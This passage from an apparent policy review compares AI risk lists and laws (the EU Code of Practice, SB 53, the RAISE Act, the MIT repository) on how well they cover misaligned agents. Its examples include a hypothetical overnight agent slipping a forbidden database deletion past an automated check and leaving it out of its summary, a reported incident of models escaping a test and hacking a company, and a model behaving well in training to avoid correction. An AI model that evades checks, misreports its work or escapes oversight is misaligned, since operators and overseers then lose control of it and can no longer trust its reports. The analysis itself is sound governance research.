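The developer must also compile a list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using sources such as incident reports and near misses. It keeps those that are specific to the most advanced models, would significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale. This second duty resembles the one in Article 9, except that the developer starts with four risks already listed.

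The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It then lists possible origins, including misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking and resistance to having goals changed. The definition has the durability of an outcome-based duty, and the list gives testers somewhere to begin.

An appendix goes further and lists sources of systemic risk in three groups. A capability is something a model can do, a propensity is something it tends to do, and an affordance is something its surroundings allow it to do. The retailer's agent shows how they differ:

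| Group | Entries | Examples from the appendix | On the overnight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 14 | Evading human oversight, long-term planning, using tools | The agent can work out which commands the automated check doesn't inspect |
| Propensities | 10 | Misalignment with human intent, lawlessness, power-seeking | The agent tends to take forbidden shortcuts to finish a task |
| Affordances and other circumstances | 13 | Access to tools, level of human oversight | The agent holds credentials for the live database, and nobody approves each step |

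The agent would need all three to slip a forbidden deletion past the check. Without the credentials, the same model with the same tendencies could delete nothing. This is the kind of simple causal model that a mechanism-derived list starts from, and it separates the sources of a risk from the risk itself. The Code doesn't specify which sources lead to which of the four risks, so developers have to work that out by writing scenarios and modelling how each risk could come about. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour and try to stop models from deceiving their evaluators.

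The Code handles propensities less well in deciding whether a model is safe enough. For each specified risk, the developer has to set measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, but including propensities is optional. This makes sense for biological weapons, where the main worry is what the model could help someone do. It makes less sense for loss of control, because two models may be equally able to evade a monitor when only one is inclined to try.

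NIST left "speculative risks" off its list, which would have made it hard to include loss of control. The Code instead invokes the precautionary principle for risks that science can't yet fully assess, and calls on developers to consider where model research is heading.

The deletion of one retailer's orders is much too small to count as a systemic risk. The tendency that caused it might count if thousands of companies used the same model. The Code places no duty on the retailer in either case, but the retailer's engineers could use the appendix as a checklist.

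### Which entries came from alignment research

The Code refers to "international approaches" and to recital 110 of the AI Act. A year before the Code, that recital mentioned problems of control relating to alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Code doesn't cite research for individual entries, so tracing them further back means comparing them with earlier research. A close match suggests a connection but doesn't prove one.

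- **Power-seeking and resistance to goal modification.** Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and to protect the goal from change.
- **Most of the dangerous capabilities.** Shevlane and colleagues, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), proposed testing models for cyber-offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, self-proliferation and awareness of their own situation. Each has a close counterpart in the appendix.
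- **Self-reasoning.** Google DeepMind researchers used this term for one of four groups of tests in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).
- **Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict.** These are the three categories that Hammond and colleagues had used for failures between agents a few months before the Code came out.

Hallucination, discriminatory bias and unreliable performance have a different history, since people worried about them long before they worried about models that resist correction.

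A lawyer seems to have contributed the "lawlessness" entry. The appendix describes lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in a similar position would have, or for the legally protected interests of those affected. An analyst adapting a duty-derived list for agents has to rewrite the entries one by one so that they don't assume a human wrongdoer, and this entry removes that assumption for every duty at once. EU-Agent-Bench, which checks whether agents act lawfully, is close to a test for lawlessness.

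### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of their requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Much of the wording in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) also appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

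| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Loss of control as a catastrophic risk | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" | Same wording |
| Loss of control as a reportable incident | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Same condition |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |

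New York has already opened registration for large developers. Its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, will start in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

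Both state laws treat a model that evades control as a hazard in itself, so an analyst can derive more about misaligned agents from them than from Article 14. They also require large developers to explain how they manage risks from using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to analyse this kind of internal use, in which an AI company's agents write the company's own software.

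The thresholds are high, however. A risk is "catastrophic" only if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that escaped its developer's control without hurting anyone would not have to be reported under the loss-of-control test.

A separate clause covers deception and doesn't require an injury. Developers must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The clause covers only deception of the developer, whereas the overnight agent would mislead the retailer's engineer, who is a user, if it left the deletion out of its summary. The developer would also have to decide whether the omission was a "technique" or a mistake,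 which depends on motive, and the log of commands may not show that.

Because of these limits, SB 53 didn't cover a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, thinks that was a mistake. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it.

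Unlike the EU, neither state requires developers to look for further kinds of risk. SB 53 provides for a yearly review of which models and developers it should cover, but not of the harmful behaviours it lists. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of the state's law in annual reports, the first due in 2028.

### Benchmarks and the Code's list

A legal text can name a mechanism before developers routinely test for it. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure this gap by checking 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks against a slightly condensed version of the Code's list, with 13 capabilities and nine propensities.

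Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. The team tested three language models on the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels best matched the experts' (kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities). Gemini then labelled the full set. A question could count towards several entries.

| Entry | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% |
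| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Misalignment | 813 | 0.4% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Power-seeking and resistance to goal modification | 15 | 0.01% |
| Operating autonomously | 5 | Under 0.01% |
| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication and self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automating AI research | 0 | 0% |
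| Collusion, mis-coordination or conflict with other AI | 0 | 0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 61.6% for hallucination because it averages the six benchmarks' shares regardless of their size.)

Even the 813 questions on misalignment mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams, so a model could answer all of them correctly and still delete the orders. The paper's estimate that 88.2% of questions are relevant to harmful manipulation has the same problem. It depends on counting hallucination and bias as components of manipulation, and only 642 questions concern the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive.

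The large percentages deserve little weight. More than half of the sample is MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and Gemini counted most of these as tests of hallucination because a wrong answer is a false statement. The sample has 115,700 MMLU questions, but MMLU's test set has only about 14,000. The sample seems to include MMLU's auxiliary training questions, which don't count towards a model's score. Some labels also look wrong. Gemini marked 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert academic knowledge, as measuring a tendency to use capabilities harmfully.

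Removing questions or correcting those labels wouldn't add any questions to the empty rows, so the zeros are more reliable. But the zeros result largely from the choice of benchmarks. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, and their sample has no tests in which an agent acts in a simulated environment. An exam question can hardly show whether a model would evade a monitor. Prandi and colleagues also left out SecureBio, a biology test that their survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic. That omission helps explain why they counted only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities.

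Specialists had built tests for some of the empty rows by then. In 2024, the research organisation METR published RE-Bench, which measures how well agents do AI research. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which covers self-replication. The Code was therefore ahead of the exam-style benchmarks that companies commonly report, but not of the researchers whose work its entries resemble.

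Nobody appears to have repeated the count with newer benchmarks, so it is hard to say how far the gap has closed. *EU-Agent-Bench* and the sepsis experiment with teams of agents both test behaviour that the six benchmarks barely cover. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the EU, describes safety benchmarks for the Code's categories as still in development. A new count of questions would be a poor measure of progress anyway, because one realistic test of whether an agent disables its monitoring is more useful than thousands of exam questions about oversight.

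### Whether the AI Act fits agents

The Code applies to developers of the largest models. For a company that builds or sells an agent, most of the Act's requirements depend on whether the agent is high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act suits agents badly even when it applies, because its drafters assumed systems that stay much the same after release and affect the world through human users. They examine five challenges, which two of them summarise in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026):

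| Challenge | What the Act assumes | Why agents are different |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Someone can check output against a correct answer | Sharing out housing aid quickly and fairly has no single correct answer, and an agent's objectives may shift during long use |
| Misuse | Providers guard against a set of familiar attacks | Attackers can hide instructions in content that the agent reads |
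| Privacy | Providers protect a fixed set of data before release | Agents keep collecting data and carry it from one context to another |
| Equity | An occasional assessment will reveal unfair decisions | An agent's decisions change with use, and wealthier users benefit more |
| Oversight | People can understand, stop and reverse what the system does | Agents act very fast, and some actions are irreversible |

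The point about misuse is the weakest of the five, because Article 15 also includes a general duty to resist attackers, which arguably covers hidden instructions even if its examples don't mention them. Unequal access to agents is a real concern, but it is a problem of distribution, not a hazard that a tester could look for in the system.

The points about performance and oversight are better supported, because an agent's mistakes may build up without any single output being obviously wrong. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and ended the month with a loss.

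Nannini and colleagues start from a more favourable reading of the Act. They think it leaves "agent" undefined deliberately, because it regulates systems by what they do rather than how engineers build them. An agent meets every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers varying levels of autonomy, possible adaptation after release, and outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The agent's legal position then depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects.

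Nobody in this debate denies that the Act covers agents. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents are AI systems under the Act, and point out that they aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The examples in *AI Agents Under EU Law* show how much this matters for agents that may run on the same model:

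| Agent | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Screens and ranks job applicants | Yes |
| Processes invoices and payments | Only if it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Only if it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |
| Writes, tests and deploys code | Not for that reason alone |

The overnight agent belongs in the last row, so the retailer would not have to do an Article 9 analysis. Yet the agent can do more damage than many recruitment tools because it can change a live database. The Act ranks systems by their intended purpose, but the danger from an agent depends heavily on its permissions. A list derived from failure mechanisms would include those permissions whatever the agent's purpose.

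The two sides also agree that some high-risk agents can't meet the requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude that these include any whose behaviour drifts in ways the provider can't trace. One difficulty is that a large enough change may count as a "substantial modification", which can require a new assessment, and a provider who can't trace the drift can't tell when it has become that large.

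One view is that the requirements are sensible, so an agent that can't meet them isn't ready for high-risk work and the law is right to exclude it. Another is that the requirements rest on wrong assumptions and may exclude useful agents without making the others safe. The reversibility requirement seems sensible, since a company that can't undo its agent's changes to people's records should probably keep a backup or not let the agent change them. The accuracy requirement seems to rest on a wrong assumption, since a provider could report an excellent score on a test that has little to do with the agent's work.

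Better guidance could settle some of this. According to Nannini and colleagues, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026. They expect the technical standards for high-risk systems to deal with agents' autonomy, but most of the drafts were confidential, so outsiders couldn't check whether they do. The draft cybersecurity standard didn't yet reflect OWASP's list of ten risks for agents, which came out after it. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the standards to address agents explicitly and the AI Office to explain what developers should do about risks that arise only when several agents interact. The Code lists such interactions as a source of risk but doesn't explain how to reduce it.

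Some time remains to do this, because the postponed high-risk requirements do not apply until 2 December 2027 for systems used in the eight listed areas and 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products. The standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026.

Nannini and colleagues advise agent providers to work out which laws apply by first making a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The same inventory contains most of what an analyst needs to draw the control structure for an STPA.

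## What coverage studies have found

In a coverage study, researchers check a set of laws, frameworks or other lists against one list of hazards and record which hazards each one addresses. The studies from 2026 mostly agree that laws and official guidance rarely deal with misaligned models or groups of agents, though one study ranked alignment as the best-covered subject. The studies also found very little coverage of job losses and concentrated power.

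### More than 1,000 governance documents

The largest of these studies is a map of AI governance by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It draws on AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents about AI. By April 2026 the map covered more than 1,000 of these documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

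The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored every document on 24 kinds of risk. A document gets a 1 if it doesn't mention the risk, a 2 if it mentions it briefly, and a 3 if it sets out measures in detail, usually over a paragraph or more. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* ranks the risks by how many documents address them. Attacks and other security weaknesses rank first, and privacy and unreliable performance are also near the top. AI welfare ranks last, just below risks from interactions between agents.

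The ranking lists only the five most covered and five least covered risks, and misalignment is in neither group. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact counts for part of the same data. It covers 684 US federal documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 2026.

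| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 332 (49%) | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 (38%) | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 38 (6%) | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 |
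| Concentration of power | 21 (3%) | 1 |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers what a model could do, such as deceive people or copy itself, while "pursuing its own goals" covers what it might be inclined to do. Federal documents mention the first about three times as often as the second. The risk tiers in the EU's Code of Practice also focus more on capabilities.

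Of the documents that mention misalignment, 26% discuss it in detail, and the figure for privacy is also 26%. So misalignment gets little coverage mainly because few documents mention it.

An analyst can list a hazard if just one selected document names it. Ten federal documents describe measures against misalignment in detail, but an analyst may not select any of them. AIR 2024 used eight government texts. Eight documents drawn at random from these 684 would have about a 37% chance of including at least one that mentions misalignment, and an 11% chance of including at least one with detailed measures. Nobody chooses laws at random, but these odds show how easily a small selection can leave the hazard out.

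The counts may also understate how many hazards an analyst could derive from the documents, because under the scoring rules a document counts only if it addresses the risk itself. A law that required a stop button without explaining why would presumably score a 1 for misalignment, but an analyst could still infer the hazard "nobody can stop the system" from that requirement.

AGORA also leaves out most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, including many of the duties that hold whatever the cause, like the rule on workplace floors. As a result, it may understate how much regulation covers AI risks in finance. Hung and colleagues compared the documents with a survey of 272 experts, who rated the finance sector as extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Fewer than 30% of the documents on any broad group of risks mention finance, but Hung and colleagues acknowledge that banks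 already work under a great deal of regulation that the archive doesn't collect.

The map shows what lawmakers have written about better than it shows what the law requires. It counts every document once, so a failed bill has the same weight as the EU AI Act. Of the documents that the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies as hard law, only 43% are enacted and 46% are defunct. Most of the archive is American, so the ranking isn't a good guide to European or Chinese law.

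The scores may also be inaccurate. CSET reports that the team chose Claude after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, which is too small a sample to reveal much about accuracy on rare risks. If Claude wrongly found multi-agent risks in 1% of the 684 federal documents, about seven of the nine recorded mentions would be false. The MIT AI Risk Initiative was still working on a systematic validation study when it published the map.

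According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the model tends to mark a document as covering a risk when the text contains a lot of governance language. It misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the map's website advises readers not to rely on that category's high rank, though Hung and colleagues still discuss it as one of the four most widely mentioned risks. Overcounting of this kind can't explain the low count for misalignment, but the model could also have missed documents that describe misalignment in unfamiliar words.

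### Eighteen frameworks and one agentic category

The auditing firm Eticas approached coverage from the other direction. Galdon Clavell and colleagues started with their own list and made a crosswalk, a table that matches its categories to those of 18 other frameworks. One of the firm's categories is Agentic AI, which covers agents that plan, use tools and act with little human involvement, alone or with other agents. Its row looks like this:

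| Best match for Agentic AI | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Close | OWASP's ten risks; AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents; the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Profile; IBM's AI Risk Atlas; AIR 2024 |
| Weak | EU AI Act; NIST's AI Risk Management Framework |
| None | ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI in organisations; NIST AI 600-1; the Council of Europe's AI convention; the OECD's AI principles; China's TC260 framework; the MIT AI Risk Repository; the W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary; four IEEE standards |

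By contrast, the firm's categories for bias, privacy and security each have close matches in at least ten frameworks. Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute the difference to when the frameworks were written. Legislators and standards bodies take years to write a framework, while agents went from experiments to common products in roughly eighteen months. On this account, the binding frameworks were written too early to cover agents, and only frameworks from 2025 or later cover them directly.

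The table doesn't quite support this. It lists a close match in AIR 2024, which came out before any of the frameworks that the text credits. The match may be with AIR 2024's category "autonomous unsafe operation of systems", which is mostly about people putting models in charge of dangerous equipment. If so, "close" overstates the match. China's framework is also an exception, since its current version dates from September 2025 but has no match. However, Eticas compared that framework only by broad category and may have missed narrower entries.

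The blank for the MIT AI Risk Repository is odder, because the repository has a subdomain for multi-agent risks and Eticas's agentic category has a sub-group called Multi-agent Integrity. The two seem to match at least weakly.

Each cell also records only the best match among the category's entries. A framework that closely matched one agentic entry would therefore get the same mark as one that closely matched them all, so a close match isn't evidence of full coverage.

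Eticas's auditors judged the matches by hand, and the paper calls them tentative. The paper also discloses that the firm sells AI audits and keeps part of its method private. Eticas therefore has a commercial reason to find that an audit against the AI Act alone is incomplete. The result still shouldn't be dismissed, because the weak match for the Act agrees with what an analyst finds by working backwards from Articles 14 and 15. But a second team should repeat the matching before anyone relies on individual cells.

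*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal analysis from outside the firm, supports the result for NIST. It argues that testing under NIST's general framework compares a fixed output with a known correct answer. An agent may take different steps on every run, so a tester who checks only the final output could approve an agent that deleted records along the way. The paper addresses method and does not count missing hazards, but it explains why a framework could mention autonomy and still be of little use for testing an agent.

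### Twenty-one instruments and the highest score for alignment

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complicates the simple pattern in the evidence so far, in which legal texts neglect misalignment and hazard lists made from failure mechanisms include it. Franklin scored 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary frameworks, international declarations and companies' own safety policies, on 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 means the instrument doesn't mention the risk, 1 means it mentions the risk without any practical provision, 2 means it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 means it contains provisions backed by enforcement.

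The average was 0.64 out of 3. Franklin grouped the 29 risks into eight domains, of which "alignment and control" had the highest average, at 1.04, and "economic and systemic" risks had the lowest, at 0.30. If legal texts and policies simply left out misalignment, "alignment and control" should have been near the bottom.

The companies' policies account for much of this. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. The AIR 2024 team left out policies of this kind. Companies write them by asking what a powerful model could do and how it might escape their control, which is a rough analysis of failure mechanisms. An analyst who reads such a policy as a source of duties will find misalignment in it, but only because someone at the company has already done that analysis.

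None of these policies scored a 3 on anything. It is also debatable whether they contain duties at all, since they are voluntary and a company can rewrite its own policy.

The choice of instruments also affects the results. Franklin picked well-known ones that bear on the most advanced AI. AGORA includes nearly every federal bill that deals substantially with AI, even one on flood forecasting that proposes AI as a research topic. Misalignment will naturally take up a larger share of Franklin's collection than of AGORA.

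Even within the best-covered domain, "deceptive alignment monitoring" scored near zero across the 21 instruments. The term means watching for a model that behaves well only while people are checking. The EU's Code of Practice would probably deserve a 2, because it has developers try to stop models from deceiving their evaluators, but a single 2 among 21 instruments would give an average of only 0.1. A retailer could therefore find plenty of official text on controlling AI but almost nothing on checking whether its overnight agent's morning summary is honest.

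When Franklin combined the scores by domain, 58% of the results were 0 and only 2% were 3. The low overall average of 0.64 therefore doesn't reflect a division of labour in which four or five instruments fully cover each risk, with enforcement, and the other 16 or so ignore it. That division would be reasonable, since a declaration on international cooperation doesn't need to cover credit scoring. Someone compiling a hazard list should still look at the highest score for each risk before the average, because one good source is enough for an entry.

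The scores are one person's judgements, although Franklin published the supporting excerpts so that others can dispute them. Several of the 29 "risks" are the absence of a control, such as a crisis coordination mechanism or safeguards against people losing skills. An instrument may therefore describe the hazard well and still score 0 because it doesn't propose that control.

Franklin thinks policies cover the risks their writers are already able to address. AI companies can test models and publish the results, so their policies deal with risks that testing addresses. The policies score almost nothing on economic risks (0.3 for Anthropic's and 0.0 for Google DeepMind's). Hung and colleagues suggest something similar about federal documents, which give more attention to risks that fit an established field of regulation, such as privacy. Franklin also points out that a company is unlikely to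 write binding rules about its own market power.

### What lists of failure mechanisms leave out

The low economic scores raise the opposite question, whether lists made from failure mechanisms miss discrimination, copyright, lost jobs and concentrated power. No study appears to have sorted AI hazard lists by how their makers derived them and then counted the hazards they omit, so the available evidence is indirect.

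The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks copied from published lists, is the best starting point. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected every classification of AI risks they could find and sorted the entries into seven domains and, in the first version, 23 subdomains. That version drew on 43 documents, which each covered 34% of the subdomains on average. None covered more than 70%.

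FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported the study's finding as companies overlooking nearly two-thirds of the risks. But the study counted published lists, not companies, and a list may omit risks that are outside its scope. A list about chatbots, for example, need not cover power stations.

The figures barely changed as the database grew. In the early 2025 version, which had 65 documents and 1,612 risks, the average document covered 8 of 24 subdomains (33%) and the broadest covered 19 (79%). The paper gives 70% instead of 79%, apparently left over from the first version. The latest version adds nine documents and brings the total to over 1,700 risks, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

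Because the governance map uses the same subdomains, the lists can be set beside the American federal documents:

| Subdomain | Share of 65 published lists | Share of 684 federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 13% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 27% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 48% | 6% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 3% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 5% |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 37% | 49% |
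| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 18% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5% | 1% |

On average, a federal document mentions about four of the 24 subdomains and a published list covers about eight, so most shares in the right-hand column should be around half of those on the left. The ratio is close to half for privacy, about an eighth for misalignment, and even lower for concentration of power. Security is more common in the federal documents than in the lists.

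Federal documents in this archive cover labour and power about as poorly as they cover misalignment, so it is hard to maintain that law deals with social harms while technical analysis deals with misbehaving models. Employment and competition law might fill some of the gap, but the archive leaves out general law of this kind.

The 65 lists come from academics, companies and governments using many different methods, so the middle column doesn't measure what mechanism-derived lists cover. A study of research papers gives a better idea of what people who analyse failure mechanisms tend to think about. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The safety papers mostly tried to anticipate risks from what AI systems could do, while ethics papers had long dealt with injustice and with harms that people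 already suffer. Both fields worked on transparency and weak governance.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found very little contact between the fields. A language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns, and 95.4% of the papers fell into the category "disengagement". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, which seems too strong, because a paper that never mentions the other field gets the lowest engagement score even though its writers may have had no reason to mention it. Still, an analyst who learns about failure modes from safety papers will probably read little about discrimination.

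The difference is partly a result of how the papers were selected. The ethics papers come from two conferences, one of which has "fairness" in its name, and many of the safety papers come from labs and researchers known for safety work. One of the study's two researchers also assigned the risk categories alone, from titles and abstracts. Because the study covers research papers, it gives only indirect evidence of what hazard lists contain.

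None of the ten risks on OWASP's list for AI agents concerns discrimination, copyright, jobs or concentrated power. OWASP set out to list security risks, so this isn't a coverage gap as defined here. But a retailer that tested its agent against only those ten risks would test for none of these harms. Microsoft's 2025 list of agent failure modes is broader and includes bias amplification, so an analysis of failure modes can include discrimination when the analysts look for it.

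Such an analysis tends to miss these harms because an analyst using FMEA asks how a part could fail, but many social harms happen when every part works. If the overnight agent does excellent work and the retailer dismisses two engineers, no component has failed and no command was unsafe.

Copyright infringement is even harder to find this way. The agent might speed up the search with code copied from a public project whose licence forbids commercial use. The search works, the tests pass, and the code's behaviour reveals no problem. Copying the code is a problem only because the law gives its owner rights over it, so an analyst has to know the legal duty to see the hazard.

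Discrimination is somewhere in between. If the faster search stops matching accented letters, customers called Zoë or Łukasz can no longer find their orders. An engineer using FMEA could find this fault and would record that the search misses some records, perhaps with a low severity score because few customers are affected. Someone starting from equality law would ask which customers are affected.

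STPA is less restricted, because the analyst begins by choosing which losses matter and could choose "employees lose their jobs" or "the company infringes copyright". But the method doesn't supply those losses, so if nobody thinks of copyright at the first step, the later steps won't add it.

### Sorting by cause and deriving from causes

The MIT repository contains a second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, which looks at first like a list derived from mechanisms. It asks the same three questions about each risk as Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and the 1,612 risks divide as follows:

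| Question | First answer | Second answer | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused it? | AI, 41% | Human, 39% | 20% |
| Was it intentional? | Yes, 34% | No, 35% | 31% |
| When did it happen? | Before deployment, 13% | After deployment, 62% | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues used these questions to label risks that others had already listed, coding each risk as its source presented it. This labeling couldn't add a hazard that all of the sources had missed. An analyst who derives hazards from causes starts with no list and uses a model of the system to produce one.

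The labels are also much less specific than failure mechanisms. If the agent deletes live orders because its copying tool reported attempts as successes, the label is "AI, unintentional, after deployment". The label is the same if the agent misreads the engineer's request or confuses two servers, though the three failures would need different fixes.

The label for intent doesn't fully separate misalignment from error either. Under the taxonomy, an outcome is intentional if it was expected from pursuing a goal. An agent that deletes old orders to speed up the search would therefore count as acting intentionally, even if it had misunderstood what the engineer wanted.

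A grid of causes can still suggest new hazards. An analyst could take an unusual combination, such as "AI, intentional, before deployment", and ask which hazards fit it. One is a model that behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. An analyst who works this way is deriving hazards from causes, and needs some idea of how training works to get from the label to a specific hazard.

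### A gap shows only against another list

The findings of every study in this section depend on the hazard list it uses to measure coverage. A researcher can report that a law doesn't cover multi-agent risks only if the list has a category for them. If the law and the list both omit a hazard, the study won't detect the gap.

A hazard list's coverage of the MIT repository can fall without any edit to the list, because the repository itself changes. Its first version had 23 subdomains, and the next figures use 24, adding multi-agent risks. A list that covered 16 of the original 23 (70%) but omitted multi-agent risks would then cover 16 of 24 (67%).

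Slattery and colleagues built their subdomains from the lists in the database, starting with an existing classification and revising it until every entry fit. Because the subdomains summarize the same lists they are used to assess, they can show that one list lacks a hazard another contains, but they can't reveal a hazard that all the lists missed.

Coverage scores also depend on how the reference list divides up risks. The repository gives socioeconomic and environmental harms six subdomains, but puts reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation, power-seeking and deception by a misaligned model mainly into one. A list with one sentence on each of those six covers 25% of the subdomains, while a list with twenty detailed tests for misalignment might cover 4%. These percentages measure breadth as the repository defines it, so a specialised list will always score low.

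MIT now uses the same subdomains for published risks, incidents and governance documents, and *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) describes a website that shows them side by side. Sharing subdomains makes comparisons much easier, including the one above between lists and federal documents, but a gap in the taxonomy will affect every dataset. The survey of 272 experts used the same 24 categories, so its ratings aren't independent of the taxonomy. Incidents also lose some detail because each one goes under a single domain, even when it involves several.

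Other researchers have started to report gaps in the repository. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) objects that it has no main category for identity governance, the work of tracking which AI agents exist, which credentials they hold and who answers for them. For the retailer, this would include noticing that last year's agent still has a working password to the order database. The repository's makers could reply that the security subdomain covers forgotten passwords, and the dispute would then be about how broad that subdomain is. The paper offers its own taxonomy to fill the gap, but its sources include the MIT repository and an OWASP list, so the taxonomy is only partly independent of the repository.

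Galdon Clavell and colleagues recognise that their crosswalk can't reveal hazards missing from Eticas, because each row is an Eticas category. They therefore reversed the comparison and checked their list against the twelve risks in NIST AI 600-1. The list covered seven directly and four partially, and intellectual property was a gap. It includes leaks of confidential business information but not copyright or patents. They left those out because they don't think an audit of a system can measure them, and they tell users to find another framework for those questions.

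Admitting the gap is better than claiming a weak match, and the check found something that the crosswalk could not. But the result depends on the choice of NIST's list. Neither Eticas's ten top-level categories nor NIST's twelve include one about lost jobs or concentrated power, so the check could not flag either subject. Checking against the MIT subdomains would have flagged both. NIST's list also covers agents poorly, so it is a poor test of whether Eticas's agentic category is complete.

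Researchers can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items both missed, without needing a third list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. A small overlap between the catches suggests that many fish remain uncaught. Software engineers have used the same reasoning to estimate how many faults two reviewers both missed.

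In the comparison of FMEA and STPA on a car's collision avoidance system, FMEA found 19 hazards and STPA found 22 after duplicates were merged, and 11 were common to both. These counts give an estimated total of 19 × 22 ÷ 11, or 38. The two methods together found 30, so both may have missed roughly eight.

This estimate assumes, unrealistically, that the methods find hazards independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Both analyses tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The problem would be worse for AI hazard lists, because their makers borrow entries from one another, which increases the overlap further.

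## Agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 as a test of both kinds of list

An incident can reveal a hazard that two lists both omit, which comparing the lists can't do. The fairest test uses incidents that happened after a list came out, because its makers couldn't have written an entry to fit them. Four events between December 2025 and July 2026 meet that condition for most of the lists discussed so far. In each, people gave an agent a legitimate task and, according to at least one account, it took a harmful step that nobody had asked for.

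### Kiro and the deleted environment

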